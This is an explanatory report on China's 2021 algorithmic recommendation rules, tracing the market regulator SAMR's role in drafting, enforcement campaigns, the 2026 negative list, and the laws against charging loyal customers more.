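# China's Market Regulator (SAMR) and the 2021 Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions

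## How the market regulator came to sign the Provisions

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the Provisions) are binding Chinese rules on the software that internet companies use to choose what users see, order search results, set terms for customers and assign jobs to workers. Four agencies issued them jointly in an order dated 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) treats them as China's first regulation aimed at AI, though they do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". Much of the text concerns online content, which China's internet regulator oversees, but one of the four signatories was the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees competition, pricing and consumer protection.

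The internet regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, in Chinese 国家互联网信息办公室). It dates from 2014 and is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy, though it also has a government title. Its central mission has always been online content, according to Sheehan, and a series of reorganisations has added cybersecurity, data policy and many other internet issues. CAC drafted the Provisions and coordinates their enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications, and a predecessor of the ministry built the government's first registers of websites. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police.

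SAMR is China's top antitrust authority, and its local counterparts in the provinces and cities had begun to work on algorithms before the Provisions existed. On 12 November 2021 the Shanghai market regulator issued trial guidelines on the algorithms that trading platforms use in their marketing (上海市市场监督管理局, *上海市网络交易平台网络营销活动算法应用指引（试行）*, 2021). The guidelines cite six laws as their basis, covering e-commerce, personal information, monopoly, unfair competition, consumer rights and prices. Apart from the personal information law, these are roughly the laws that a market regulator brings to the subject.

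Article 2 of the Provisions sets their scope. In the English version by a Stanford translation project, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), it covers five types of algorithm used to provide information to users in mainland China:

- generative or synthetic algorithms, which produce content;
- personalised recommendation;
- ranking and selection, as in a list of trending topics;
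- search filtering;
- dispatching and decision-making.

The Provisions have "recommendation" in their title, but they also cover the dispatch algorithms that assign orders to food-delivery riders and set their deadlines and pay. These algorithms count as providing information to their users.

Sheehan sorts most of the duties into three groups. The first requires providers to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" and to intervene manually in trending lists that do not. The second gives users the right to delete the tags attached to them, turn off recommendations, and get an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects them. The third covers business conduct. It bans monopolistic or unfair competition and unreasonable price differences based on a customer's characteristics, and it requires providers to protect pay and rest for workers managed by dispatch algorithms. Separately,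 providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must file them in an algorithm registry. Sheehan thinks content was the original motive and the other two groups were added later.

The official arrangement differs slightly. 齐鲁晚报 (2022), a newspaper summarising material from CAC and the Xinhua news agency, put the ban on monopoly among the rules for information services, next to the ban on manipulating public opinion. It listed workers and consumers with minors and the elderly, as groups to whom providers owe particular care. The Provisions have no separate chapter on market regulation, and SAMR's subjects are spread through a text that CAC had organised around its own subjects.

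### From CAC's draft to a joint order

CAC published a draft in its own name on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. The draft's last article gave 2021 as the year of entry into force but left the month and day blank, so CAC evidently hoped to be quick. CAC adopted the final text at an internal meeting on 16 November. The order that issued the Provisions, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), records that adoption and then the agreement of MIIT, MPS and SAMR. The heads of all four agencies signed. SAMR is therefore a co-issuer, which means it shares in interpreting and enforcing the joint rule, but it agreed to a text that CAC had already adopted.

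The table shows the main changes side by side. The August text comes from DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

| Subject | CAC's draft, August 2021 | Joint text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Article 3: CAC and its provincial offices alone | Article 3: CAC coordinates; telecommunications, public security and market regulators supervise within their own remits |
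| User tags | Article 10: no discriminatory or biased tags | Article 10: ban on such tags gone |
| News | No separate article | Article 13: permit for news services, no fake news |
| Competition | Article 13: no self-preferencing or improper competition, within a longer list of manipulations | Article 15: separate article on restricting or obstructing other providers, monopoly and improper competition |
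| Older users | No separate article | Article 19: services suited to their needs, safeguards against fraud |
| Workers | Article 17: sound dispatch algorithms and a general duty to ensure workers' rights | Article 20: the same, with pay and rest named |
| Consumers | Article 18: "lawful rights and interests"; no unreasonable differences in price | Article 21: "fair trading rights"; the same ban |
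| Fines | Article 27: 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | Article 31: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Interpretation | No article | Article 34: CAC together with the other three |

The revision tightened the draft in some respects and loosened it in others. The fines rose, the subject matter widened, and Article 2 replaced "information content" with "information", a term that better fits a delivery order or a price. But the Provisions only encourage providers to break up repetitive feeds and make their ranking rules easier to understand, which the draft had required. They also dropped the six-month minimum for keeping logs and users' express right to demand a remedy when an algorithm harms them.

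The most interesting deletion for consumers is the draft's ban on discriminatory tags. A tag is a label in a company's records that marks someone as, for example, a frequent traveller who rarely compares prices. Under the draft, a company could have broken the rules by creating a discriminatory tag, even before any customer paid more because of it. Article 21 of the Provisions still forbids unreasonable price differences, but a regulator now has to look for the difference in treatment. Graham Webster includes the deletion in his list of changes for DigiChina but doesn't give a reason for it.

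Articles 20 and 21, the two that matter most to workers and consumers, were already in the August draft as Articles 17 and 18. SAMR signed months later, so its signature cannot by itself explain them. Sheehan calls the worker article an "addition" in a passage about changes between the draft and the final text, which can mislead readers, but correctly notes a few pages later that the August draft already protected workers. The article was an addition to the content-centred project that the Provisions grew out of, and Sheehan traces it to public anger over a 2020 magazine exposé on delivery riders. The drafters only made it more specific between August and December.

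SAMR may still have influenced the two articles, since a draft in CAC's name alone is weak evidence that CAC alone thought of everything in it. According to Sheehan, a CAC bureau usually writes the text of a rule, often with help from outside academics and technical experts, and circulates it to the other bureaus. The text then goes to other ministries, and only after that to the public. CAC revises it and sends it round the ministries again before publishing the final version, which agencies that oversee part of the subject sometimes co-issue. Sheehan believes that the Provisions took this path. If so, SAMR probably saw the text before 27 August as well as after. It had also worked with CAC on the same problem in July 2021, when the two led seven agencies in issuing guidance on delivery riders.

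### Who wrote Article 15

Observers most readily credit SAMR with Article 15 of the Provisions, which bars providers from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other internet services, obstruct the normal operation of services that others lawfully provide, or engage in monopolistic or improper competition. Sheehan calls the article "likely directly attributable" to SAMR's arrival as a signatory. The argument rests on motive and timing. From 2020 to 2022, SAMR campaigned against China's large platform companies, an effort that ended in changes to the laws on monopoly and unfair competition. CAC wanted other agencies to support its rule and sign it. The competition article appeared in the same months as SAMR's name, and Sheehan sees it as the product of bureaucratic bargaining. Webster had reached much the same conclusion in January 2022, also using the word "likely".

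This is an inference, and neither writer presents it as more than that. Sheehan's explanation of the worker article has firmer support, because advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the exposé had prompted it. There is no such testimony for Article 15.

The two texts offer some further support for the idea that SAMR was protecting its jurisdiction. In the draft, Article 13 covered improper competition, and CAC itself could fine companies that breached it. In the Provisions, Article 15 covers improper competition, and breaches fall under Article 32, which sets no penalty of its own and refers them to other laws and rules. SAMR enforces the laws that apply to monopoly and unfair competition.

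Other details fit less well. Draft Article 13 already barred improper competition, so the subject was not new. The draft also barred traffic hijacking and self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own goods or services above those of rivals, but the final text dropped both terms. It is odd that an antitrust authority gained an article but lost the express ban on self-preferencing at the height of a campaign against platforms, though its lawyers may have thought the general wording on monopoly was sufficient.

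The competition language had a second possible source. On 17 September 2021, while the comment period was still open, nine party and state bodies signed a set of general guidelines on algorithms, translated by DigiChina as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). The last point is a warning against using algorithms to suppress competition. The signatories were SAMR, CAC, MIIT, MPS, the party's propaganda department and the authorities for education, science, culture and broadcasting. By mid-September, algorithms and competition were therefore a shared concern across much of the government, and CAC could have taken the point from the guidelines or from a public comment. SAMR did not bring the subject into the Provisions, and the evidence supports at most the conclusion that it probably had a hand in making competition a separate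 article.

### Whether signatures follow subject matter

A simpler explanation than bargaining is that SAMR may have had to sign for the Provisions to be valid. Article 9 of the *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, covers matters that fall within the powers of two or more departments and are not yet ripe for a State Council regulation. The departments concerned must make rules on such matters jointly, and a rule that one of them makes alone is void. CAC could publish a draft on prices by itself, but a final version without SAMR would have been open to the objection that it had no force. On this view, the price article in the August draft was reason enough for SAMR to sign, with or without Article 15.

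If that is right, SAMR should sign the algorithm rules that affect markets and not the others. The earliest case fits. In November 2019 CAC issued rules on online audio and video that banned using deep learning to spread fake news, and the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator co-signed them. The November 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters) also fit. CAC had again published the draft alone, and MIIT and MPS joined it on the final text, but SAMR did not. The main duties in Sheehan's summary concern labels on synthetic material, fake news, consent to the editing of faces and voices, and security assessments, which give a market regulator little to do.

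SAMR's absence from the 2023 measures on generative AI is harder to explain. CAC released a draft on 11 April 2023, according to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) by the law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所). The final order, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), lists seven agencies: CAC, MIIT, MPS, the state planning commission, the education and science ministries and the broadcasting regulator. Yet Article 4 of the measures, as reproduced in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), forbids companies to use advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition.

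That clause shows that CAC can issue a rule that mentions competition without SAMR's signature, so the agencies that sign a rule only loosely match its subject matter. It also makes Article 15 weaker evidence that SAMR shaped the text, since a similar ban appeared two years later in a text that SAMR never signed. The two bans do differ, though only in degree, because the 2023 ban is a single line in a list of general principles, whereas Article 15 stands alone and describes particular conduct towards rivals.

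SAMR returned as a signatory in 2026, on CAC's measures for AI companions and similar human-like services. CAC had published the draft on 27 December 2025, again in its own name (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), but CAC, the planning commission, MIIT, MPS and SAMR all signed the final measures of 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the obligations article by article and lists no ban on monopoly or unfair competition. It does list rules closer to consumer protection. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and parents must be able to limit what a child spends. If subject matter explains SAMR's signature here, it must be through SAMR's consumer work. The same guide names the other four signatories as authorities that may summon a provider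 after a safety incident, but includes SAMR only under "other authorities".

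## How the four agencies enforce the Provisions

Enforcement of the Provisions can start with a complaint. Article 22 requires providers to set up a convenient channel for complaints, state how and how quickly they will handle them, and tell the complainant the result. Article 30 lets any person or organisation report a breach to CAC's offices or to "relevant departments", whether or not they have first complained to the company. The office that receives the report must deal with it promptly, but the article sets no specific deadline.

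Under Article 3, each agency enforces the Provisions within its existing duties and CAC coordinates, with the same division in the provinces and cities. The Provisions do not assign particular articles to particular agencies. Market regulators handle complaints about prices because other laws already make them responsible for pricing. It is less clear which agency should handle a rider's complaint about a dispatch algorithm, since the labour ministry did not sign the Provisions.

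Under Article 28, CAC and the other agencies assess and inspect algorithms, tell the provider about any problems and set a deadline for fixing them. The provider must keep network logs, cooperate with the inspectors and give them technical help and data. This duty is important for checking prices and dispatch, because customers and riders see only their own prices and deadlines, and usually only the company's records show what everyone else got. Article 29 requires the inspectors to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential.

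### Two routes to a penalty

After the inspection, some breaches fall under Article 31, which sets its own penalties, and others under the referral clause, Article 32, which sets none. The Chinese text is the best source for the lists of articles, because DigiChina's English version of Article 31 prints Article 16 twice. The English text at Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, has the correct list.

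| Subject | Breaches under Article 31 | Breaches under Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 9, first paragraph (databases of illegal content, labels on synthetic material); 10 (user tags); 14 (fake accounts, rigged rankings) | 6 (mainstream values); 9, second paragraph (removing illegal content); 11 (front pages and trending lists); 13 (news) |
| Users and consumers | 8 (models that induce addiction or overspending); 16 (disclosure); 17 (opting out, explanations); 22 (complaints) | 18 (minors); 19 (older people); 21 (price differences) |
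| Workers | None | 20 (pay, rest, dispatch algorithms) |
| Competition | None | 15 (monopoly, obstruction of rivals) |
| Oversight | 7 (internal controls); 24 and 26 (algorithm registry) | 27 (security assessment); 28, second paragraph (logs, cooperation with inspectors) |

Under Article 31, each of the four agencies can penalize breaches within its own remit. If a law or State Council regulation already covers the breach, the agency applies that law or regulation. Otherwise, it issues a warning or a public criticism and orders the provider to correct the problem by a certain date. The agency orders the provider to suspend information updates and fines it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. CAC raised the range of fines after its draft.

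Articles 15, 20 and 21 all fall under Article 32, so the Provisions set no fine for the three matters closest to SAMR's work. It is more likely that the drafters expected other rules to supply the penalties for duties under Article 32 than that they cared less about SAMR's subjects, because several of CAC's own central concerns, including news and the promotion of mainstream values, also fall under that article. Article 8, which bans algorithms that lead users into excessive spending, is close to SAMR's consumer protection work and does carry a fine. Article 4, on fairness and transparency in general, is listed neither under Article 32 nor among the articles that carry a fine.

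Suppose a hotel-booking site does not disclose how its pricing software works and charges a loyal customer 600 yuan for a room that a new customer can book on the same terms for 500. The loyal customer complains, and the local market regulator inspects the company.

The secrecy breaches Article 16, which requires providers to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms, so Article 31 applies. Unless another law sets a penalty for the breach, the site will get a warning and a deadline. It will normally pay nothing if it publishes a proper explanation in time, but it risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if it refuses. The extra 100 yuan on the room breaches Article 21 and falls under Article 32. The regulator cannot fine the site for this under the Provisions, however many customers it has overcharged. To impose a fine, the regulator has to prove a breach of another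 law, for example on prices or consumer rights.

If the site also refused to hand over its booking records, it would breach Article 28, and Article 32 would again apply. Oddly, the Provisions set no fine for hiding evidence from inspectors, although they do set one for hiding an algorithm's general principles from the public.

### What CAC keeps and what it shares

CAC alone runs the algorithm registry. A provider whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch, giving its name, the type and use of the algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. Using an algorithm to set prices or assign work does not by itself trigger this duty. CAC's national and provincial offices then have thirty working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. Under Article 25 they register any filing whose papers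 are complete, so receiving a number does not mean that an official has approved the algorithm. They also cancel filings that a provider obtained with false material. Article 33 adds a warning and, in serious cases, a suspension of updates and a fine in the same range as Article 31.

The Provisions assign three other tasks to CAC "together with" the other three agencies. They grade algorithms for closer or lighter supervision, based on influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of the data and degree of interference in what users do (Article 23). They also carry out assessments and inspections (Article 28) and officially interpret the Provisions (Article 34). On that wording, SAMR could not decide alone what counts as an "unreasonable" price difference under Article 21.

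The Provisions are based partly on the State Council's general regulation on internet information services, *互联网信息服务管理办法*. In July 2026, CAC published a second draft revision of that regulation, which would not improve SAMR's position. Article 4 describes the powers of CAC, the telecommunications authority, the police and the state security organs one by one, but leaves market regulators among the "other" departments that supervise within their own duties.

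### Enforcement by campaign

The agencies have enforced the Provisions largely through "special actions", campaigns lasting a few months in which officials name the problems, companies check themselves, and inspectors follow up.

CAC ran the first campaign. On 8 April 2022, its secretariat sent instructions to the provincial cyberspace offices, published in English by DigiChina as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). Companies had until early December to check their algorithms against the Provisions, correct faults, appoint responsible staff and file with the registry. CAC was to lead a joint group that would inspect some companies on site. The notice focuses on large platforms that can influence public opinion, and it doesn't mention prices or delivery riders. It refers to "relevant departments" without naming SAMR.

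The second campaign was closer to SAMR's work, and SAMR co-signed the notice. CAC, MIIT, MPS and SAMR ran the campaign from 12 November 2024 to 14 February 2025. The technology news site TechNode listed its targets: repetitive feeds, rigged trending lists, harm to gig workers, price discrimination against loyal customers, and poor services for groups such as minors and the elderly. CAC still received the public's reports, through a dedicated email address.

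This campaign came with a checklist, which 蔡明 goes through for clients of the law firm Guantao (观韬) in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The same product must have the same original price for every user. Platforms must explain who can get a coupon and on what conditions, and must give the real reason when a user fails to get one. TechNode reported that the agencies told food delivery platforms to disclose how they estimate delivery times, calculate fees and plan routes, and to give riders a way to appeal. An inspector can check the original-price rule by comparing two phones, whereas Article 21 requires a judgment about whether a price difference is unreasonable.

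In Shanghai, the city's cyberspace office carried out the campaign with the communications administration, the police and the market regulator, according to the market regulator's May 2025 reply to a proposal from a member of the municipal people's congress about platforms' responsibility for traffic accidents (上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025)). Under the agencies' joint guidance, the delivery platform Ele.me announced nine measures on its algorithms.

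The most concrete change concerned delivery times. When riders jump red lights to arrive early, their fast trips enter the data the software uses to estimate delivery times. Later deadlines are then shorter, and more riders break the rules to meet them. The agencies had platforms remove from that data any orders that involved traffic violations or had implausibly short delivery times. Platforms also replaced the exact delivery minute with a time window. The market regulator says its own part was to hold joint guidance sessions and formal talks with the platforms, in which it pressed them on riders' safety, pay and training. The reply mentions no fine under the Provisions. It also gives no accident figures, so it doesn't show whether the streets became safer.

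Shanghai's agencies continued their work after the campaign ended. In a later reply, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), the regulator described how agencies jointly guided the city's three large delivery platforms in 2025, using a voluntary SAMR standard. This time the party's social work department coordinated, and the cyberspace office was one of several participants.

### The negative list

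In January 2026 the authorities turned from general duties to a trial "negative list" of specific practices that platforms should avoid. The list covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. CAC called a meeting on 3 February to press for its use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms*. Representatives of 19 large platforms attended, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

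CAC announced the first results on 8 May. Fourteen platforms had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan, the delivery company, published 13 measures on transparency, overtime and order allocation. The travel site Qunar set up a task force on price transparency and on price discrimination against repeat customers.

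Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that several platforms promised not to assign orders by a worker's gender, age or past record of accepting jobs. They also promised not to charge users different prices for the same product on the same terms based on their browsing history, spending record or willingness to pay. Platforms had also largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries. These commitments are far more exact than Articles 20 and 21, and an inspector or a journalist could test some of them. But most are only promises so far, and CAC itself admitted that some platforms had corrected problems selectively or were waiting for competitors to move first. It threatened special inspections and penalties for serious violations.

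SAMR seems to have had no formal part in the list. An editorial in the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026), attributes it to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body that CAC serves. According to Xinhua, local cyberspace offices carry it out with "relevant government departments", which probably include market regulators. Digital Policy Alert's description names only CAC, so its label of "competition authority" for the responsible body looks like a misclassification.

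SAMR and CAC do sign together when they make binding rules on platforms. They jointly issued *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), which covers the terms and rules that trading platforms write for their users. The measures took effect on 1 February 2026, and the order lists SAMR first.

CAC does not appear to have published a second count for the list since May, or any penalties under it. Later figures come from related efforts. On 9 September an official of the party's Central Social Work Department said that joint work on platform algorithms had expanded from 8 large platforms in 2025 to 25 large and local ones in 2026, and that complaints about unfair dispatch and opaque pay rules had eased (科技日报, 2026). In some places the delivery timer now stops while a rider waits at a red light.

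By 10 November, 18 companies in freight, ride-hailing, delivery and courier services had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms covering more than 25 million workers, according to 中国青年网's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026). Meituan and Taobao's instant-delivery service had by then abolished fines for lateness, continuing a change that CAC had reported in May as progress under the negative list. The November report does not mention the list and attributes the change to the negotiations.

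### Small fines and other laws

The Provisions are arguably weak. The highest fine is 100,000 yuan, which would hardly affect a large platform, and it applies only when a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The articles on competition, workers and prices carry no fine. More than four years after the rules took effect, CAC was still complaining about companies that would not change unless their rivals did. 第一财经 called this symbolic compliance and asked for penalties that would deter it.

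Defenders of the system can reply that the Provisions were never meant to work alone. Campaigns can change an algorithm without a fine, as the disappearance of lateness penalties suggests. Other laws also allow much larger sanctions. According to 第一财经, SAMR fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan in July 2026 for abusing a dominant market position. That fine is more than 50,000 times the maximum in Article 31.

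SAMR's handling of the freight platform Huolala supports the reply better, because the algorithm was part of the problem. SAMR supervised the company as it corrected its conduct under competition law. Huolala stopped using algorithms to push down freight rates, refunded 120 million yuan in unreasonable charges, and cut its average commission from about 11% to about 9%. The lower commission should save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year (张宏 in 每日经济新闻, 2026). At the same press conference, SAMR reported penalties of 3.597 billion yuan on seven platforms that had tolerated "ghost" takeaway outlets. Those penalties are weaker evidence, because officials presented the case as one about platforms' control of sellers, not about algorithms.

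SAMR has also begun to write rules on conduct that overlaps with the Provisions. On 17 June 2026, after a price war among food-delivery platforms, it published ten draft rules on their subsidies. Xu's *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars* (2026) reports that the draft would ban long-term, large-scale subsidies that hamper competition, as well as sales below cost. Platforms would have to publish information before and after each subsidy campaign. They could not pass the cost to restaurants or riders, or use algorithms or control over traffic to force restaurants to take part, according to *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026) by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. It gives the example of an 18-yuan portion of dumplings from which the restaurant received 1.25 yuan.

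An algorithm that forces restaurants into a price war might well breach Article 15 of the Provisions. Yet 戴小河 (2026) of Xinhua lists the laws on monopoly, unfair competition, prices, e-commerce and food safety as the legal bases for SAMR's draft. SAMR took comments until 17 July and said it would finish the text quickly, but it does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The reply has limits, because a ban on abusing a dominant position applies only to companies that have one, so it does not help the customers of a small booking site. Big cases are also slow and few, whereas Article 21 covers every sale that an algorithm prices. The authorities seem to accept part of the criticism. In September 2026 SAMR promised closer supervision of platforms' data, algorithms and traffic (央视新闻's *主播说联播*, 2026), and Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into four travel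 platforms over high commissions and opaque algorithms. According to 第一财经, a planned revision of the e-commerce law would add proportional fines and the power to suspend the business concerned.

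## The ban on unreasonable price differences between consumers

Article 21 of the Provisions applies to companies that run recommendation algorithms and sell goods or services to consumers. They must protect consumers' fair trading rights, and they may not use algorithms to give consumers unreasonably different prices or other terms because of characteristics such as preferences and trading habits. The best-known example is charging loyal customers more than new ones, known in Chinese as "big data killing the familiar" (大数据杀熟). The article doesn't use that phrase, and it also protects new customers who pay more than loyal ones.

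Article 21 applies only to companies that provide the algorithmic service themselves, so it covers a booking site but not obviously an independent hotel that sells through the site. It protects only consumers, so a restaurant that pays a higher commission than its neighbour would have to rely on a different rule. The difference must also be based on the consumer's characteristics, which excludes a price that rises for everyone as rooms sell out. The article names only preferences and trading habits, but it gives them as examples, so a customer's type of phone or spending power probably counts too.

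Price is the only trading term the article names, again as an example. The wording would apply equally to coupons, delivery charges and cancellation deadlines. Search ranking is a more doubtful case because it affects which offers a customer sees, not the terms of each offer.

The Provisions don't define "unreasonable". In DigiChina's translation, the article bans unreasonable differences "and other such unlawful activities", which suggests that the drafters thought other laws already made such differences unlawful. Liu Jian, an antitrust official at SAMR, said that the complex interests on platforms make it difficult to set clear boundaries for their conduct (Cheng, 2026, *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds*).

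### How a profile becomes a price

A platform that personalises prices starts with its records of what each user viewed, bought and abandoned. Its software uses these records to estimate how likely the user is to buy at each of several prices. It then multiplies each probability by the profit on a sale at that price and picks the price with the highest result.

Suppose a booking site pays a hotel 420 yuan for a room and can sell it for 480, 500 or 550. With invented but plausible probabilities, the expected profit per user in yuan looks like this:

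| User | At 480 yuan | At 500 yuan | At 550 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60% × 60 = 36 | 30% × 80 = 24 | 10% × 130 = 13 |
| Ordinary | 70% × 60 = 42 | 65% × 80 = 52 | 30% × 130 = 39 |
| Loyal | 95% × 60 = 57 | 90% × 80 = 72 | 80% × 130 = 104 |

The site earns most by charging the new user 480, the ordinary user 500 and the loyal user 550. Nobody at the company has to decide to penalise loyalty, because the software sets the higher price from data showing that the loyal user rarely looks elsewhere.

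The site can get the same result by listing one price of 550 yuan for everyone and giving the new user a 70-yuan coupon and the ordinary user a 50-yuan coupon. It can also rank expensive hotels higher for the loyal user, who then pays more for a different room.

Personalised pricing can raise profits substantially. *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价*, a 2026 commentary by 听风译码, cites research on Netflix by the economist Benjamin Shiller. Shiller estimated that personalised prices based on ordinary demographic data would have raised profits by 0.3%, and prices based on browsing histories by 14.55%. These estimates cover one American company and don't show that any Chinese platform prices this way. The idea is older than the Chinese phrase. In 2000 Amazon tried different prices on 68 DVDs, charging new customers $22.74 and existing customers $26.24 for one of them. Amazon apologised, refunded the difference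 and called the pricing a random test.

### The laws behind the article

Since the referral clause sends breaches of Article 21 elsewhere, a regulator has to find another law that fits. These are the main candidates:

| Law | Test | Who enforces it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Law, Article 18 | Search results tailored to a consumer, with no untailored option | Market regulators | Fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 if serious |
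| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions that give people unreasonably different prices or terms | CAC and other departments within their remits | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover if serious |
| Price Law, Article 14 | Price discrimination against other businesses; misleading prices that trick consumers or businesses into a deal | Market regulators | Up to five times the illegal gains; for misleading prices without such gains, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
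| Anti-Monopoly Law, Article 22 | A dominant company treats equivalent customers differently without good reason | SAMR and provincial regulators it authorises | 1% to 10% of the previous year's turnover |
| Consumer protection regulations of 2024, Article 9 | Different prices for the same thing on equal terms, without the consumer's knowledge | Market regulators | Where platform rules are the means: one to ten times the illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if there are none |

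The closest match to Article 21 is Article 24 of the personal information law, which uses almost the same words, including "unreasonable", and had been in force for two months when the four agencies signed the Provisions. But the internet regulator, CAC, leads enforcement of that law, even for complaints about prices.

The Price Law's ban on price discrimination protects only other businesses, not consumers. A draft guide that Beijing's market regulator issued in May 2025 repeats this limit. A loyal customer would have to show that the higher price was also misleading. In 2025, SAMR and the state planning commission drew up a revision of the law that also targets algorithmic discrimination, according to China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025). However, market regulators were still applying the existing Article 14 in cases SAMR published in October 2026.

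The Anti-Monopoly Law allows much larger fines, but a regulator must first define a market and prove that the company dominates it. Once dominance is proven, price differences based on consumers' ability to pay, preferences or habits may count as abuse under the antitrust guidelines for platforms, which a State Council commission issued in February 2021. Under these guidelines, two customers are not in different positions merely because the platform has learned different things about them. A platform can still justify a difference by a customer's actual needs and normal trade practice, an introductory offer to new users within a reasonable period, a random draw under fair rules, or any other reason it can prove legitimate.

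A 2024 rule on unfair competition online drops the requirement that a company be dominant and keeps the justifications based on customers' needs, introductory offers and random draws. As the Beijing guide restates the rule, however, the conduct must also obstruct or disrupt services that other companies lawfully provide, which an extra 50 yuan on a hotel bill would rarely do.

### Shanghai's list

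Shanghai's market regulator gave some practical guidance on what "unreasonable" means seven weeks before the Provisions. Its trial guidelines of November 2021 list facts that a platform should not use to set a consumer's terms: how often the consumer has viewed an item, willingness and ability to pay, dependence on the platform, frequency of purchases, and brand of device. This comes close to banning the calculation in the hotel table, regardless of the resulting price.

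The guidelines then list acceptable reasons for a price difference, which are those in the antitrust guidelines plus the protection of vulnerable groups. Platforms often excuse a difference by saying that a coupon was random. Under the guidelines, a regulator should check whether everyone in the draw had an equal chance, and whether the platform used people's habits or spending power to limit who could take part.

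The guidelines have no penalties of their own and apply only to platforms in Shanghai. They were probably most useful as a warning of how the local regulator would interpret the personal information law, which they cite for the ban on unreasonable differences. They also include an instruction to avoid discriminatory tags, which CAC had put in its August draft and then dropped from the national text.

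### From fairness to secrecy

The test in the 2024 consumer regulations is easier to apply than the one in Article 21. A regulator only has to decide whether the platform set different prices for the same thing, on equal terms, without the consumer's knowledge, not whether the price difference was reasonable. Two sets of rules that took effect in 2026 build on this test.

Order 116, the measures on platform rules that SAMR and CAC issued jointly, repeats the ban on unreasonable price differences in Article 31 and applies the penalties of the Consumer Protection Law. In serious cases, that law also allows regulators to close a business or revoke its licence. Platforms must give inspectors accurate data, and regulators can summon the managers responsible.

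Article 31 of Order 116 mentions neither data nor algorithms, although news reports presented the order as a ban on big-data pricing. The article forbids a platform from using "platform rules" to set unreasonably different prices for consumers. The measures define platform rules as service agreements and trading rules drafted in advance for users in general. A company could therefore argue that a pricing model isn't a platform rule if it appears in no such document. A regulator might answer that the model carries out the platform's trading rules, but the text doesn't settle the point.

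The planning commission, SAMR and CAC issued rules on internet platform pricing that close most of this gap and have been in force since 10 April 2026. Article 15 of these rules, translated in PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*, covers "data, algorithms, platform rules, and other means". It lists willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences and habits. It binds merchants on a platform as well as the platform itself, so it covers a hotel that Article 21 might miss.

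The drafters also removed a defence from Article 15. In the version they published for comment in August 2025, the ban applied only where a platform had no legitimate reason for the price difference, according to GMT8 Press. Article 15 still applies only if the consumer doesn't know about the price difference, and 环球网 reports that the rules encourage platforms to publish how they set dynamic and differential prices. A platform that openly charged loyal customers more might therefore comply with Article 15 but still breach Article 21, because disclosure doesn't make a price difference reasonable.

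It isn't clear how much a platform has to disclose. If it only states deep in the user agreement that prices may vary, a customer would learn very little about why one room costs 50 yuan more.

*China prepares for new online platform price rules* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on 9 April, the day before the rules took effect, the three agencies announced that they had held a meeting to press platforms on compliance. Guangdong has since added the same ban to its provincial consumer regulations, in force since 1 October 2026. *广东：“大数据杀熟”可处违法所得10倍罚款* (吴, 2026) reports that the penalties match those in the national consumer law.

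### One room at three prices

In the hotel example, the site offers the same room at the same minute, with the same cancellation terms, at three prices. A new user with a first-order coupon is offered 480 yuan, an ordinary user 500, and a loyal user whom the software classifies as willing to pay that much 550.

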